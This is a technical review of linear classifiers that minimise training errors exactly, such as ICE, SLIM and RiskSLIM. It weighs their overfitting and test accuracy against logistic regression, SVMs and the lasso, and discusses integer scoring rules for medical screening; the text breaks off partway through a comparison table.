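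Huang shows that the rates of missed cases and false alarms are hard to estimate separately. In K-fold cross-validation, an analyst divides the data into K parts and tests a classifier on each part after fitting it to the others. Each fit puts the boundary in a slightly different place, so the two estimates approach the final classifier's true rates only at the rate N^(−1/3). The training error rates are too low, but they approach the true ones faster, at N^(−1/2). In simulations with one feature and 100 cases in each class, tenfold cross-validation tracked the separate error rates less accurately than the training errors did. Cross-validation overestimates the overall error rate only slightly, with a bias of order N^(−2/3).

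### Choosing among tied hyperplanes

Usually many rules share the lowest training error count, although the theory so far treats the exact classifier as a single rule. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016) notes that the minimiser need not be unique, so "minimise training errors" doesn't define one method. Vapnik's bound gives all the tied rules the same upper limit on error on new data. Logistic regression normally has only one solution unless the classes are separable or some features duplicate others.

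Hyperplanes with the same number of training errors may label the training points identically, like the two hospital rules in the first section, or differently, like the thresholds of 2.5 and 6.5 on the eight cases in the second section. With large samples, the choice between tied hyperplanes with the same labelling matters less, because the gaps between neighbouring points become small. Tied hyperplanes with different labellings can still be far apart, as the risk-score example suggests.

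When hyperplanes tie, ICE keeps the last one it tests, which depends on how the program sorted the data. That order is unrelated to accuracy on new cases, so an analyst needs a second criterion to choose among the tied hyperplanes.

The usual choice, as in the 2023 experiments with ICE, is the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest points. A boundary far from the known cases is less likely to misclassify new cases that differ from them only slightly. He and Little cite a 2014 mixed-integer program by Tang and colleagues that looks for such a boundary under the 0-1 loss.

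For the hospital's eight patients, the boundary with the widest margin is x₁ + x₂ = 5.5, which is close to the original rule. But on the four new patients in the first section, that boundary makes the same mistake as the original rule, while the admissions-only rule, which has a narrower margin, makes none. On the eight cases with two tied thresholds, the margins are also equal, so comparing margins doesn't help choose between them. The hospital could prefer the tied rule with fewer features, which is easier to use and here happens to predict better. Measuring one feature on a different scale can also change which boundary has the widest margin without changing any error count.

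### Exact search in other kinds of model

Researchers have found the same problem with other models. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, studied programs that look for if-then rules. On many real data sets, a more extensive search led to less accurate predictions. One explanation is that a longer search has more chances to find a rule that fits the training data by luck. If half of all patients return, a meaningless rule that picks out five patients has a 1 in 32 chance of picking only patients who returned, so about 31 of 1,000 such rules would look perfect.

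Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed starting with a quick search and widening it in stages until a stopping criterion is met. This often gave more accurate rules than either a quick search or a moderately extensive one. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) later found that a wider search improved accuracy with some simple methods of scoring rules but reduced it with more complex ones. Linear classifiers with few features are a much smaller class than sets of if-then rules, so a search is less likely to find one that fits the training data well only by chance.

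The closest study of noise comes from regression, which predicts a number. Best subset selection tries every group of k features and keeps the one with the lowest squared error. The lasso is a convex substitute that limits the total size of the weights, which sets some of them to zero and shrinks the others. In 2016 Bertsimas, King and Mazumder used a MIP solver for the exact search and reported that best subset selection consistently predicted better than the lasso. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) repeated the comparison with more noise in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*. They found that best subset selection generally did better when the signal was strong, and the lasso did better when it was weak.

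Hastie and colleagues used the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the rest. The 2016 experiments used ratios of about 2 to 10. At a ratio of 6, a perfect model would explain 86% of the variation, which they call "unheard of" in practice. They consider 20%, a ratio of 0.25, more typical of noisy observational data. They also argue that the lasso is more than an approximation to the exact search, because its shrinkage makes its predictions change gradually when the data change, while the exact search can jump to a different set of features. A simplified "relaxed" lasso, which partly undoes the shrinkage, did best overall. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) found the same pattern and improved the exact search's predictions by adding shrinkage.

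Exact linear classifiers jump in the same way, as the eight cases with tied thresholds showed. They also make fewer training errors than classifiers fitted with hinge or logistic loss only when the classes overlap. If the overlap is mostly noise, the largest training gains from exact fitting are the least likely to carry over to new data. If the overlap comes from a few distant outliers, the exact classifier may be more reliable than its substitute, because no single case can add more than one to its loss. The regression results therefore aren't enough to show whether exact classifiers make fewer errors on new data, since in classification the exact method and its substitute also minimise different losses.

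Decision trees provide a better parallel, because they can also be built by minimising either errors or a surrogate. Greedy methods such as CART build a tree one question at a time, choosing each question with a surrogate such as Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are. Optimal methods search for the tree with the fewest training errors within a size limit. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 109 real data sets. With trees of at most three, four or five questions in sequence, the optimal ones were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 points more accurate on test data. Trees optimised just as thoroughly for Gini impurity were significantly less accurate on test data than those optimised for training errors, which supports the case for minimising errors directly.

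The advantage of optimal trees depended on controlling their size. Without tuning, they overfitted small samples and did worse than greedy trees with the same depth limit. When van der Linden and colleagues chose the size by cross-validation, this problem disappeared, and on artificial data the tuned trees remained more accurate than greedy ones as the researchers flipped more labels. On the real data, greedy trees with no depth limit were slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but about five times as large.

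van der Linden and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to trees whose questions use weighted sums of features, and a linear classifier is the simplest such tree. Tuning is also harder to transfer. A tree can lose a few questions, but an exact linear classifier that uses all its features has no size setting to reduce. An analyst worried about overfitting would have to limit the number of features or the size of the weights, or give up a few training errors for a wider margin.

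## What the experiments show on new data

In theory, an exact linear classifier may predict new cases better or worse than a good approximate one, depending on the data and the sample size. In the most direct test, He and Little used five-fold cross-validation to compare ICE with an SVM, logistic regression (LR) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) on 14 real data sets. ICE produced provably optimal solutions on only six of them. On the other eight they ran it on selected samples (coresets), so those classifiers may make more training errors than an optimal one would.

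### Six data sets with exact solutions

The next table gives each method's average accuracy, in per cent, on the training data and then on the test data. The label BT comes from the paper.

| Data set | N | D | Accuracy on | ICE | SVM | LR | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 283 | 3 | training data | 77.35 | 72.21 | 72.39 | 73.10 |
| | | | test data | 74.39 | 71.23 | 72.28 | 74.74 |
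| Caesarian | 72 | 5 | training data | 81.75 | 71.93 | 76.49 | 76.14 |
| | | | test data | 61.33 | 60.00 | 58.67 | 58.67 |
| Cryotherapy | 89 | 6 | training data | 95.49 | 92.11 | 90.99 | 90.99 |
| | | | test data | 83.33 | 85.56 | 82.22 | 82.22 |
| Voicepath | 704 | 2 | training data | 96.93 | 96.77 | 96.02 | 96.48 |
| | | | test data | 97.59 | 97.02 | 96.03 | 96.88 |
| BT | 502 | 4 | training data | 79.50 | 74.96 | 76.06 | 75.81 |
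| | | | test data | 74.06 | 72.67 | 73.27 | 73.07 |
| Sepsis | 975 | 3 | training data | 94.49 | 94.13 | 94.13 | 94.13 |
| | | | test data | 94.15 | 93.74 | 93.74 | 93.74 |

ICE was more accurate than the best of the three other methods by an average of 2.8 percentage points in training and about 0.1 points on new cases. It had the highest test accuracy on four of the six data sets, while LDA did better on Haberman and the SVM did better on Cryotherapy.

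ICE classified about four more cases correctly than the best rival on each of Voicepath, BT and Sepsis, and one more on Caesarian. It classified one fewer correctly on Haberman and two fewer on Cryotherapy. Its net lead is about ten cases out of 2,625. If two equally accurate rules disagreed on 5% of those cases, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11.

Comparing against the best of three rivals is a strict test, because an analyst can't know in advance which one will do best on new cases. The averages against each rival show that an analyst who always used the same rival would have done worse than the best of the three.

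| Rival | ICE's average lead in training (points) | ICE's average lead on test data (points) | Test wins for ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3.9 | 0.8 | 5 of 6 |
| LR | 3.2 | 1.4 | 6 of 6 |
| LDA | 3.1 | 0.9 | 5 of 6 |
| Best of the three | 2.8 | 0.1 | 4 of 6 |

The comparison with logistic regression is the most encouraging result for exact fitting. ICE classified more cases correctly on every data set, about 28 more in total, and kept a little under half of its training lead. It kept about a fifth of its training lead over the SVM.

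A larger lead in training did not mean a larger lead on test data. On the four data sets where ICE led the best rival by more than three points in training, it trailed slightly on average on test data. On Voicepath and Sepsis, it led by less than 0.4 points in training and by about half a point on test data. Those two data sets have more than 300 cases per feature, while Caesarian and Cryotherapy have about 15. With so few cases per feature, an exact search can far more easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

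On the Sepsis data, the three other methods have identical accuracy, which would happen if all three predicted the more common outcome for every patient. ICE, the exact classifier, classifies only about four more patients in 975 correctly, so it too may identify very few of the rarer cases.

The Voicepath figures are inconsistent. When He and Little fitted ICE to all 704 cases, it reached 97.30% accuracy. In five-fold cross-validation, each case appears in four of the five training sets, so the classifier fitted to all the cases would average about 97.30% across those sets. An exact classifier fitted separately to each training set can't average less, yet the table gives 96.93%. Either that figure is wrong, the splits were not ordinary five-fold splits, or some of the solutions were not optimal.

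### The 2023 results

He and colleagues had earlier run ten-fold tests on four of these data sets, using slightly larger versions of three of them. The next table gives the average test error rates, with standard deviations across the ten test sets in brackets.

| Data set | ICE | SVM | LR | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 23.8% (6.8) | 25.8% (5.7) | 26.4% (6.8) | 27.1% (6.0) |
| Caesarian | 37.5% (16.8) | 42.5% (13.9) | 43.8% (15.1) | 43.8% (15.1) |
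| Cryotherapy | 9.0% (10.5) | 17.8% (10.1) | 9.0% (9.2) | 16.7% (9.0) |
| Voicepath | 3.7% (1.4) | 4.0% (1.7) | 3.7% (1.3) | 3.9% (1.1) |

ICE did best on Haberman and Caesarian and tied with logistic regression on Cryotherapy and Voicepath. On a fifth data set, whose classes a hyperplane can separate, no method made any errors. The ties contradict the caption's claim that ICE always did better on average than the other methods. The Cryotherapy tie is unsurprising, because logistic regression matched ICE's training error rate on that data set. On Voicepath, ICE had a lower training error rate than logistic regression, 2.7% against 3.4%, but did no better on new cases.

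The standard deviations are large because the test sets are small. Each Caesarian test set has eight patients, so a single patient changes the error rate by 12.5 points. ICE's five-point lead over the SVM is four patients out of 80. The standard deviations exaggerate the uncertainty about which method is better, since a difficult test set is usually difficult for every method. The variation in the difference between two methods on the same test set would be a better measure, but the published tables give only an average and standard deviation for each method.

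Such rankings change easily. On the Cryotherapy data set, ICE had a lower test error rate than the SVM in the earlier paper (9.0% against 17.8%) but a higher one in the later paper (16.7% against 14.4%). The later paper used 89 rows instead of 90 and five folds instead of ten.

### Larger data sets without a proof

On the eight data sets where He and Little used coresets, ICE's results were much better. The next table gives the test accuracy of ICE and the best rival, along with ICE's lead in percentage points on training and test data. The names are again the paper's labels.

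| Data set | N | D | ICE, test | Best rival, test | Training lead | Test lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai4i | 10,000 | 6 | 97.40% | 96.90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AIDS | 2,139 | 23 | 87.61% | 86.58% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| AL | 243 | 14 | 98.36% | 95.51% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| AV | 2,043 | 7 | 88.31% | 87.33% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| RC | 3,810 | 7 | 92.55% | 92.81% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| DB | 1,146 | 19 | 79.74% | 70.61% | 5.6 | 9.1 |
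| SO | 1,941 | 27 | 76.04% | 74.81% | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| SS | 51,433 | 3 | 86.68% | 82.71% | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The average lead is 2.4 points on both the training and test data, though DB alone accounts for nearly half of the test average. ICE lost only on RC. The classifiers without a proof of optimality therefore kept far more of their training advantage on test data than the six exact ones did.

The SS result is the most informative. A linear classifier with three features can hardly overfit some 41,000 training cases, and ICE's training and test accuracy are almost the same. Each test set has more than 10,000 cases, which limits the chance variation in a single accuracy figure to about a third of a point. ICE's four-point lead, about 2,000 cases over the whole data set, is too large to be due to chance, so the other methods must have found worse boundaries.

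But the lead on SS doesn't depend on exact search. In *EXACT* (2022), short for "expected accuracy optimization", Karpukhin, Dereka and Kolesnikov had proposed another way to reduce errors directly, using an approximate method. It adds random noise to the score and maximises the expected share of correct predictions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a case with a margin of 1 gets the right prediction 84% of the time, and one with a margin of −1 gets it 16% of the time. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient methods work. The noise shrinks during training until the expected accuracy is nearly the ordinary accuracy.

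In *Deep-ICE*, He, Miao and Little ran this method on SS and got a test accuracy of 86.53%, against 86.72% for ICE and 82.75% for an SVM. So a gradient method with no guarantee of optimality achieved about 95% of ICE's lead over the SVM. The SS results are good evidence for minimising errors instead of a convex surrogate, but they give little reason to require a proof of optimality.

### How strong were the rivals?

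He and Little tuned the SVM by trying widely spaced settings, and they describe no tuning for logistic regression or LDA. Poor settings could understate a rival method's accuracy, and the nine-point lead on DB is some reason to suspect that they did.

*Deep-ICE* includes a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is logistic regression. Its test accuracy on DB was 74.77%, while the logistic regression in the ICE paper reached 69.39%. The logistic loss is convex, so two complete fits to the same data, with overlapping classes and no penalty on the weights, should give essentially the same boundary. At least one fit must therefore have stopped early, used a penalty or used different data. The papers list different numbers of features for DB, 19 and 9, but their SVM results are almost identical, which suggests that the data were the same. ICE leads the stronger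 logistic fit by 4.9 points, compared with 9.1 for the weaker one.

The direct method from *EXACT* may also have performed unusually poorly in that comparison. On Voicepath, its training and test accuracy were both 92.47%, about five points below a plain SVM. Both figures stayed the same when He, Miao and Little used two or three hyperplanes instead of one. A model that predicted the same class for everyone would show the same pattern.

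In *Deep-ICE*, the linear version of the method, ICE, beat the SVM and the gradient-trained linear classifier on test data on all 11 data sets, but some of its results are hard to explain. On Caesarian, the supposedly exact classifier had a training accuracy of 74.55% and a test accuracy of 82.67%, while the ICE paper gives 81.75% and 61.33% for the same method and number of patients. The approximate method from *EXACT* reached 79.50% in training on Caesarian, higher than the 74.55% marked as optimal, and it also had a higher training accuracy than ICE on BT. No linear classifier can beat an exact one on the same training data, so either the methods used different splits or the solutions marked as exact were not optimal.

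The way ICE's final classifier is chosen could also affect its reported test accuracy. With coresets, the published procedure returns a list of high-scoring classifiers. He, Miao and Little recommend generating many good candidates so that an analyst can choose among them by "validation or test performance". Choosing by validation performance is sound because it leaves the test data unused. If the test data influenced the choice, the reported test accuracy would be too high. Selection on test data would produce results like those on Caesarian, where training accuracy is mediocre and test accuracy is much higher, but unusual splits of the 72 patients could do the same.

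Another risk comes from how the data were prepared. To satisfy the general-position assumption, He, Miao and Little removed duplicate cases and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00000001 to the features. This noise is far too small to affect an SVM, but an exact search can use differences of any size. If fifty patients have the same value for one feature, the noise gives each a slightly different value, and a hyperplane that lies almost along that value can split them according to the noise. Avoiding training errors in this way is not evidence of better accuracy on new patients.

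### Do fewer training errors predict fewer test errors?

An appendix to *Deep-ICE* examines many more classifiers than the four fitted to each data set. For five small data sets, the program listed every labelling of the training data that made fewer errors than an SVM. He, Miao and Little then tested two hyperplanes for each labelling, one that passes through D data points and one found by linear programming. The next table gives the average number of labellings that beat the SVM in training and the share whose hyperplanes also beat it on test data.

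| Data set | Labellings that beat the SVM in training | Also better on test, hyperplane through data points | Also better on test, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 8,922 | 61% | 69% |
| BT | 5,150 | 62% | 70% |
| Caesarian | 4,430 | 54% | 66% |
| Voicepath | 124 | 44% | 44% |
| Sepsis | 6 | 17% | 79% |

On the first three data sets, most classifiers with fewer training errors than the SVM also did better on new cases, but between 30% and 46% did not. On Voicepath, most did not. The thousands of labellings are not independent evidence, since many differ in only a few cases and succeed or fail together. He, Miao and Little also left the SVM's setting untuned to keep the comparison simple.

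The last two columns differ only in where the hyperplane lies among positions that give the same training labels. On Caesarian, the position changes the share of successes by 12 percentage points. A hyperplane through data points is poorly suited to prediction, because a new case very similar to one of those points can fall on either side. He, Miao and Little also found no clear evidence that the SVM's wide-margin hyperplane consistently predicted better than other hyperplanes with fewer training errors. The 2023 choice of the widest margin is therefore reasonable, but these results don't show that it is the best.

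### Other methods that minimise errors directly

Before ICE, Nguyen and Sanner tested their smoothed version of the 0-1 loss on seven data sets against an SVM, logistic regression and the Bayes point machine, which approximates an average over many plausible linear classifiers. The smoothed loss gave fewer training errors than all three on every data set except Sonar, whose classes a hyperplane can separate.

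None of this helped on new data. Nguyen and Sanner state that, without added outliers, the smoothed loss did about as well as the other methods, but they left out the figures for lack of space. This is the least favourable result for direct optimisation, because it covers ordinary data with 6 to 60 features and comes from researchers who were arguing for the 0-1 loss.

The results changed somewhat when outliers were added. These were an extra 10% of points, spread evenly over a range twice as wide as the data and all given the same class. The next table gives the test error rates.

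| Data set | Smoothed 0-1 loss | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Liver | 40.9% | 42.6% |
| Cmc | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| Heart | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Indian | 26.4% | 26.6% |
| Pima | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Sonar | 27.7% | 28.1% |

The smoothed loss did better on five of the seven data sets, with an average lead of 0.6 points over the best alternative. Only the leads on Breast, Liver and Pima exceed half a point, and the standard deviations range from about 2 to 7 points. It did worse on Cmc and Heart, despite making fewer training errors on both. The outliers in the experiment are close to the worst case for convex losses, since they are distant and all pull the boundary the same way. The experiment supports the claim that the 0-1 loss resists outliers, but it doesn't show that real data contain many outliers of this kind.

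Karpukhin and colleagues ran a comparison that was fairer to the rival methods. They tested linear classifiers on ten data sets, some with more than two classes, and tuned the settings with 50 random trials scored on part of the training data. Their direct method had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on nine data sets in training and six in testing. Logistic regression from scikit-learn, a standard software library, had the highest or joint-highest test accuracy on seven. On average, the direct method was more accurate than this version of logistic regression by 1.1 points in training and 0.6 points in testing.

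The direct method's lead on new cases comes from three data sets. It beat its best rival by 0.9 points on breast cancer, 2.4 on car and 2.8 on cylinder-bands, even though its accuracy on cylinder-bands fell by ten points between training and testing. On audit-risk, it classified every training case correctly but only 96.7% of the test cases, while logistic regression got 99.2% of the training cases and 98.7% of the test cases right. The results depend on a single test set for each data set. The standard deviations that Karpukhin and colleagues report come from repeating the training with different random starts, so they don't reflect how much the accuracy would change with other test cases.

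Choosing among approximate methods can matter as much as choosing between an approximate method and a direct one. *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers* (2019) reports that on most data sets LDA was about as accurate as linear classifiers fitted with a smoothed 0-1 loss or the logistic loss, but on some it was significantly worse. In the ICE experiments, LDA was the best of the methods compared with ICE on Haberman and the worst on AL, where it was seven points behind logistic regression.

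### Do the results refute overfitting?

He and Little conclude that their experiments refute "the notion that the optimal solution necessarily overfits the data". Because of the word "necessarily", one data set where the optimal solution does not overfit is enough to refute it. SS would be one if its classifier were provably optimal, and among the data sets solved exactly, BT and Sepsis are reasonable counterexamples. But few statisticians would defend so strong a claim. They usually worry that exact search is more prone to overfitting than minimizing a surrogate loss, especially on small, noisy samples.

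In the six exact cases, however, ICE overfit more than its rivals. Its accuracy fell by an average of 6.8 points between training and test data, compared with 3.6 for the SVM, 5.0 for logistic regression and 4.6 for LDA. On Caesarian, ICE's accuracy fell by 20 points. Because ICE started with a higher training accuracy, it lost nearly all of its average lead over the best of the other methods but did not fall behind. A classifier that overfits in this way can still be a good choice, though its training accuracy is a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

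None of these experiments gave the exact classifier a way to limit overfitting, such as a cap on the number of features. Theory suggests that a cap could help. *Best Subset Binary Prediction* (2016) analyses the linear classifier with the fewest training errors among those that use at most a set number of the available features. The error bound depends on the number of available features only through its logarithm, so adding irrelevant ones raises the bound only slightly. If s is the number of features used and p the number available, the expected excess error rate is at most of order s·ln(max(p, N))/N under two conditions. The best possible rule must be a linear classifier that stays within the cap, and every case's probability of being positive must be clearly different from one half, for example above 70% or below 30%. Without the second condition, the bound is roughly the square root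 of that quantity.

With 1,000 cases and three features chosen from 20, the two bounds are about 2% and 14%, ignoring constants. Exact fitting should therefore do best when outcomes are fairly predictable and worst when many cases are close to 50-50. The second condition is easier to meet when all the features take only a few values. Such features also violate ICE's general-position assumption, so a mixed-integer solver would suit these data better.

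A decisive test would need training sets small enough for the search to finish and test sets large enough to keep chance differences small. The SS data could supply both. An analyst could draw 100 random samples of 500 cases, fit an exact classifier to each, and test it on the remaining cases, about 50,900. At ICE's reported speed, the searches would take about four hours in total. If two rules disagreed on 5% of the test cases, chance variation in the difference in their accuracy would be about a tenth of a percentage point. Fitting to the full data is less promising. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, a 0-1 loss solver under a strict time limit had very poor training accuracy on 10,000 or more cases, while a version with the logistic loss reached its optimum on 10 million.

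The other methods would need to be tuned just as carefully, using only the training data, and should include a smoothed 0-1 loss as well as the usual convex losses. Logistic regression with an adjusted threshold would be easy to add. After fitting the model, the analyst keeps the weights, sorts the cases by score and moves the threshold to the position with the fewest training errors. If this closed most of the gap between logistic regression and the exact classifier, an exact search over all the weights would add little.

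The analyst should also fix the rule for choosing among tied hyperplanes before looking at any test results, and report the difference between methods on each sample. Repeating the test with larger samples and on other data sets would show how large a sample must be for exact fitting to match logistic regression. The 0-1 loss should help with outliers but may hurt with random noise near the boundary, and the existing experiments don't separate these two effects. Flipping some labels at random in one version of the test and adding distant outliers in another would separate them.

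## Exactly optimised scoring rules

Exact search may be more useful when a linear classifier must also be short enough to use by hand. Such a classifier, called a scoring rule, has few features and small whole-number points. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to judge the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) reports that a panel of physicians agreed on those points. The designers of SAPS II, a rule for intensive care, fitted a logistic regression, multiplied its weights by ten and rounded them. Rounding can add errors that the fitted model did not make.

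### How rounding spoils a fitted rule

Suppose a hospital has records of 80 patients in four equal groups. Each patient has x₁ earlier admissions and takes x₂ regular medicines. Logistic regression gives the score 0.69x₁ + 0.35x₂ − 2.08. Rounding each number to the nearest whole number gives x₁ − 2, which leaves out medicines.

| Admissions | Medicines | Returned | Fitted score | Rounded: x₁ − 2 | 2x₁ + x₂ − 6 |
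|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 of 20 | −1.39 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 of 20 | −1.39 | −1 | −4 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 of 20 | +1.39 | −1 | +4 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 of 20 | +1.39 | +2 | +4 |
| **Errors** | | | **16** | **28** | **16** |

The rounded rule misses the patients with one admission and eight medicines, and its accuracy drops from 80% to 65%. Multiplying the fitted score by 2.885 before rounding gives 2x₁ + x₂ − 6, a whole-number rule that makes the same predictions as the unrounded rule.

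Scaling up creates a different problem if the hospital wants probabilities. Logistic regression converts a score of 4 to a 98% risk, but only 80% of the patients with that score returned. The hospital would have to divide the score by 2.885 before converting it.

The lasso adds to the error from rounding, because it also shrinks the weights it keeps. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of lasso weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The shrinkage distorts the rule, and rounding then removes half its features.

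### Minimising errors over whole-number points

Ustun and Rudin's Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM) searches among whole-number rules from the start. It minimises

(errors ÷ N) + C × (number of features used) + ε × (sum of the points, ignoring signs).

The points usually run from −10 to 10. C is the most training accuracy that the analyst will give up to remove one feature. With 1,922 patients and C = 0.01, a feature stays only if it prevents at least 20 errors. The last term is too small to affect accuracy or the number of features, and only makes the optimiser choose x₁ + x₂ over 2x₁ + 2x₂.

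For the 80 patients above, x₁ + x₂ − 4 also makes 16 errors and uses smaller points than 2x₁ + x₂ − 6. The best rule with one feature makes 28 errors, and the best with none makes 40. Each added feature therefore reduces the error rate by 12 patients in 80, or 15 percentage points. SLIM keeps both features if C is below 0.15 and drops both if it is above.

A solver handles this as a MIP with the usual error variable for each case. SLIM adds an on-off variable for each feature, which must be 1 if the feature has any points. An analyst can then limit the model to five features by capping the sum of these variables, or allow one feature only if another is present. Limiting the points also lets the analyst calculate a safe value for the large constant M. For a patient with one admission and eight medicines, with points between −10 and 10 and a constant term between −100 and 100, no score is below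 −190, so an M just above 190 is safe.

Yes-or-no features, which violate the general-position assumption behind ICE, make this program easier to solve. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) gave all cases with the same features and outcome a single weighted error variable. When cases with the same features had opposite outcomes, the program required an error for one outcome or the other, which raised the lower bound on the error count before the search began.

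Before the search, SLIM can also discard cases that every near-optimal rule must classify the same way. It finds them by solving an easier version of the problem, and removing them doesn't change the answer. On a bankruptcy data set of 250 firms, this removed over 40% of the cases when the starting rule gave every feature zero points, and over 80% with a better starting rule.

### What whole numbers cost in accuracy

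Ustun and Rudin proved that whole-number weights can match the training accuracy of any linear classifier that puts no case exactly on its boundary, provided the weights may be large enough. Let P be the number of weights, counting the constant, X the length of the longest feature vector, and γ the smallest distance of any case from the boundary. Whole numbers from −Λ to Λ are enough if

Λ > X√P ÷ (2γ).

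The proof scales the weights up to length Λ and rounds them. Rounding moves each weight by at most a half, so no score changes by more than X√P/2. Every score is at least Λγ away from zero, so no prediction changes.

For the 80 patients, the theorem requires whole numbers up to 12, although the rule x₁ + x₂ − 4 uses none above 4. A single patient very near the boundary could raise the requirement into the hundreds, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that points between −10 and 10 are enough for a given data set. In Ustun and Rudin's experiments, the limit on points seemed to reduce accuracy mainly in rules with many features, where the lasso sometimes did better.

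A small set of possible rules also makes chance fits less likely. With K possible rules and N training examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule's true error rate is no higher than its training error rate plus √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2N). For 1,922 patients and 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most about 17 percentage points for rules that may use all 33 features, and at most about 10 for rules limited to five. Limiting the number of features lowers this bound but can raise the training error by excluding a useful feature.

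### Screening for sleep apnoea

Those 1,922 patients come from a study with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, and 77% of them had obstructive sleep apnoea. The doctors wanted a rule that used at most five of the 33 yes-or-no features and gave false alarms for no more than 20% of healthy patients. Known risk factors could not count against a diagnosis. Within those limits, the rule had to detect as many apnoea cases as possible. Ustun and Rudin gave the solver an hour per fit and tested the results with tenfold cross-validation.

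| Method | Features in final model | Apnoea cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Elastic net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Linear SVM | 31 | 62.7% | 19.8% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 33 | 64.3% | 20.8% |
| Ridge regression | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |

Ridge regression is logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights, and the elastic net combines that penalty with the lasso's. Only the first three methods met all the doctors' conditions. SLIM's sensitivity was about five points lower than ridge regression's, but it used 25 fewer features. Its lead over the lasso in sensitivity overstates its advantage, because the lasso rule also raised far fewer false alarms. The elastic net is a closer comparison because its false-alarm rate was similar to SLIM's, and SLIM's sensitivity was 17 points higher. The study did not include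 the relaxed lasso, which did best in Hastie and colleagues' regression experiments.

The published rule predicts apnoea if the total is above 1.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A 64-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 27 gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points, so the rule predicts apnoea. The paper also restates the rule in words, but that version predicts apnoea in a woman only if her body mass index is at least 40 and she is either 60 or over or has high blood pressure, so this patient would be negative. The restatement omits women who qualify by being both 60 or over and hypertensive, a mistake anyone can find by adding up the points.

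Ustun and Rudin also tested SLIM on eight public data sets, with ten minutes per fit. The solver proved its rules optimal on four. On breast cancer data, SLIM matched the lasso's 3.4% test error with two features instead of nine. On spam email, SLIM had an error rate of 6.3% with 34 features, compared with 10.0% for the lasso with 28. Ridge regression had an error rate of 26.3% on the same emails. Such a large gap between ridge and the lasso suggests that ridge was poorly tuned, because both become ordinary logistic regression when the penalty is weak enough.

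### From yes-or-no predictions to risks

SLIM gives a prediction but no probability. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* recommends the 0-1 loss unless the search becomes too hard or the user needs probabilities. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) presented RiskSLIM, which does give probabilities. It keeps SLIM's whole-number points and penalty per feature but minimises the average logistic loss. Because the solution is exactly optimal for this surrogate loss and not for the 0-1 loss, the rule may make more errors than a SLIM rule of the same size.

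The logistic loss is convex, so its tangents never rise above it. The highest of several tangents therefore gives a lower bound on the loss at every point. A cutting-plane method finds the integer solution that is best according to this bound, adds a new tangent there, and repeats.

Suppose 80% of a group of patients return, and each patient gets the same whole-number score w between −5 and 5. The search starts with a tangent at w = 0.

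| Tangent added at w | Actual loss there | Best w under all tangents so far | Lower limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 5 | −0.807 |
| 5 | 1.007 | 1 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.513 | 2 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.527 | 1 | 0.513 |

The lower limit now equals the actual loss at w = 1, so no other score can have a lower loss. The search proved this after computing the loss at four of the 11 possible scores.

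With many features, each round of the basic method requires solving a full MIP, and the rounds get harder. On artificial data with 20 features and 50,000 cases, the basic method stalled at the 86th round and still had a poor rule after six hours. RiskSLIM instead runs a single branch-and-bound search and adds a tangent whenever the search reaches a whole-number solution. On the same data, it found a rule within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and the optimal rule in just under four hours. RiskSLIM's solver uses the individual cases only to compute tangents, whereas SLIM needs an error variable for every distinct case. For a fixed number of features, RiskSLIM's running time therefore grows in proportion to N.

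### How much better than careful rounding?

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with several rounding methods on six data sets. Each rule could use at most five features, with points from −5 to 5, and RiskSLIM could run for up to 20 minutes. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Unit weights replace every fitted weight with +1 or −1. Tuned rounding fits 1,100 penalised logistic regressions, rounds the weights of each, adjusts the points one at a time to lower the loss, and chooses among the results by cross-validation. The last column gives the optimality gap that remained when RiskSLIM's solver stopped.

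| Data set | N | Plain rounding | Unit weights | Tuned rounding | RiskSLIM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
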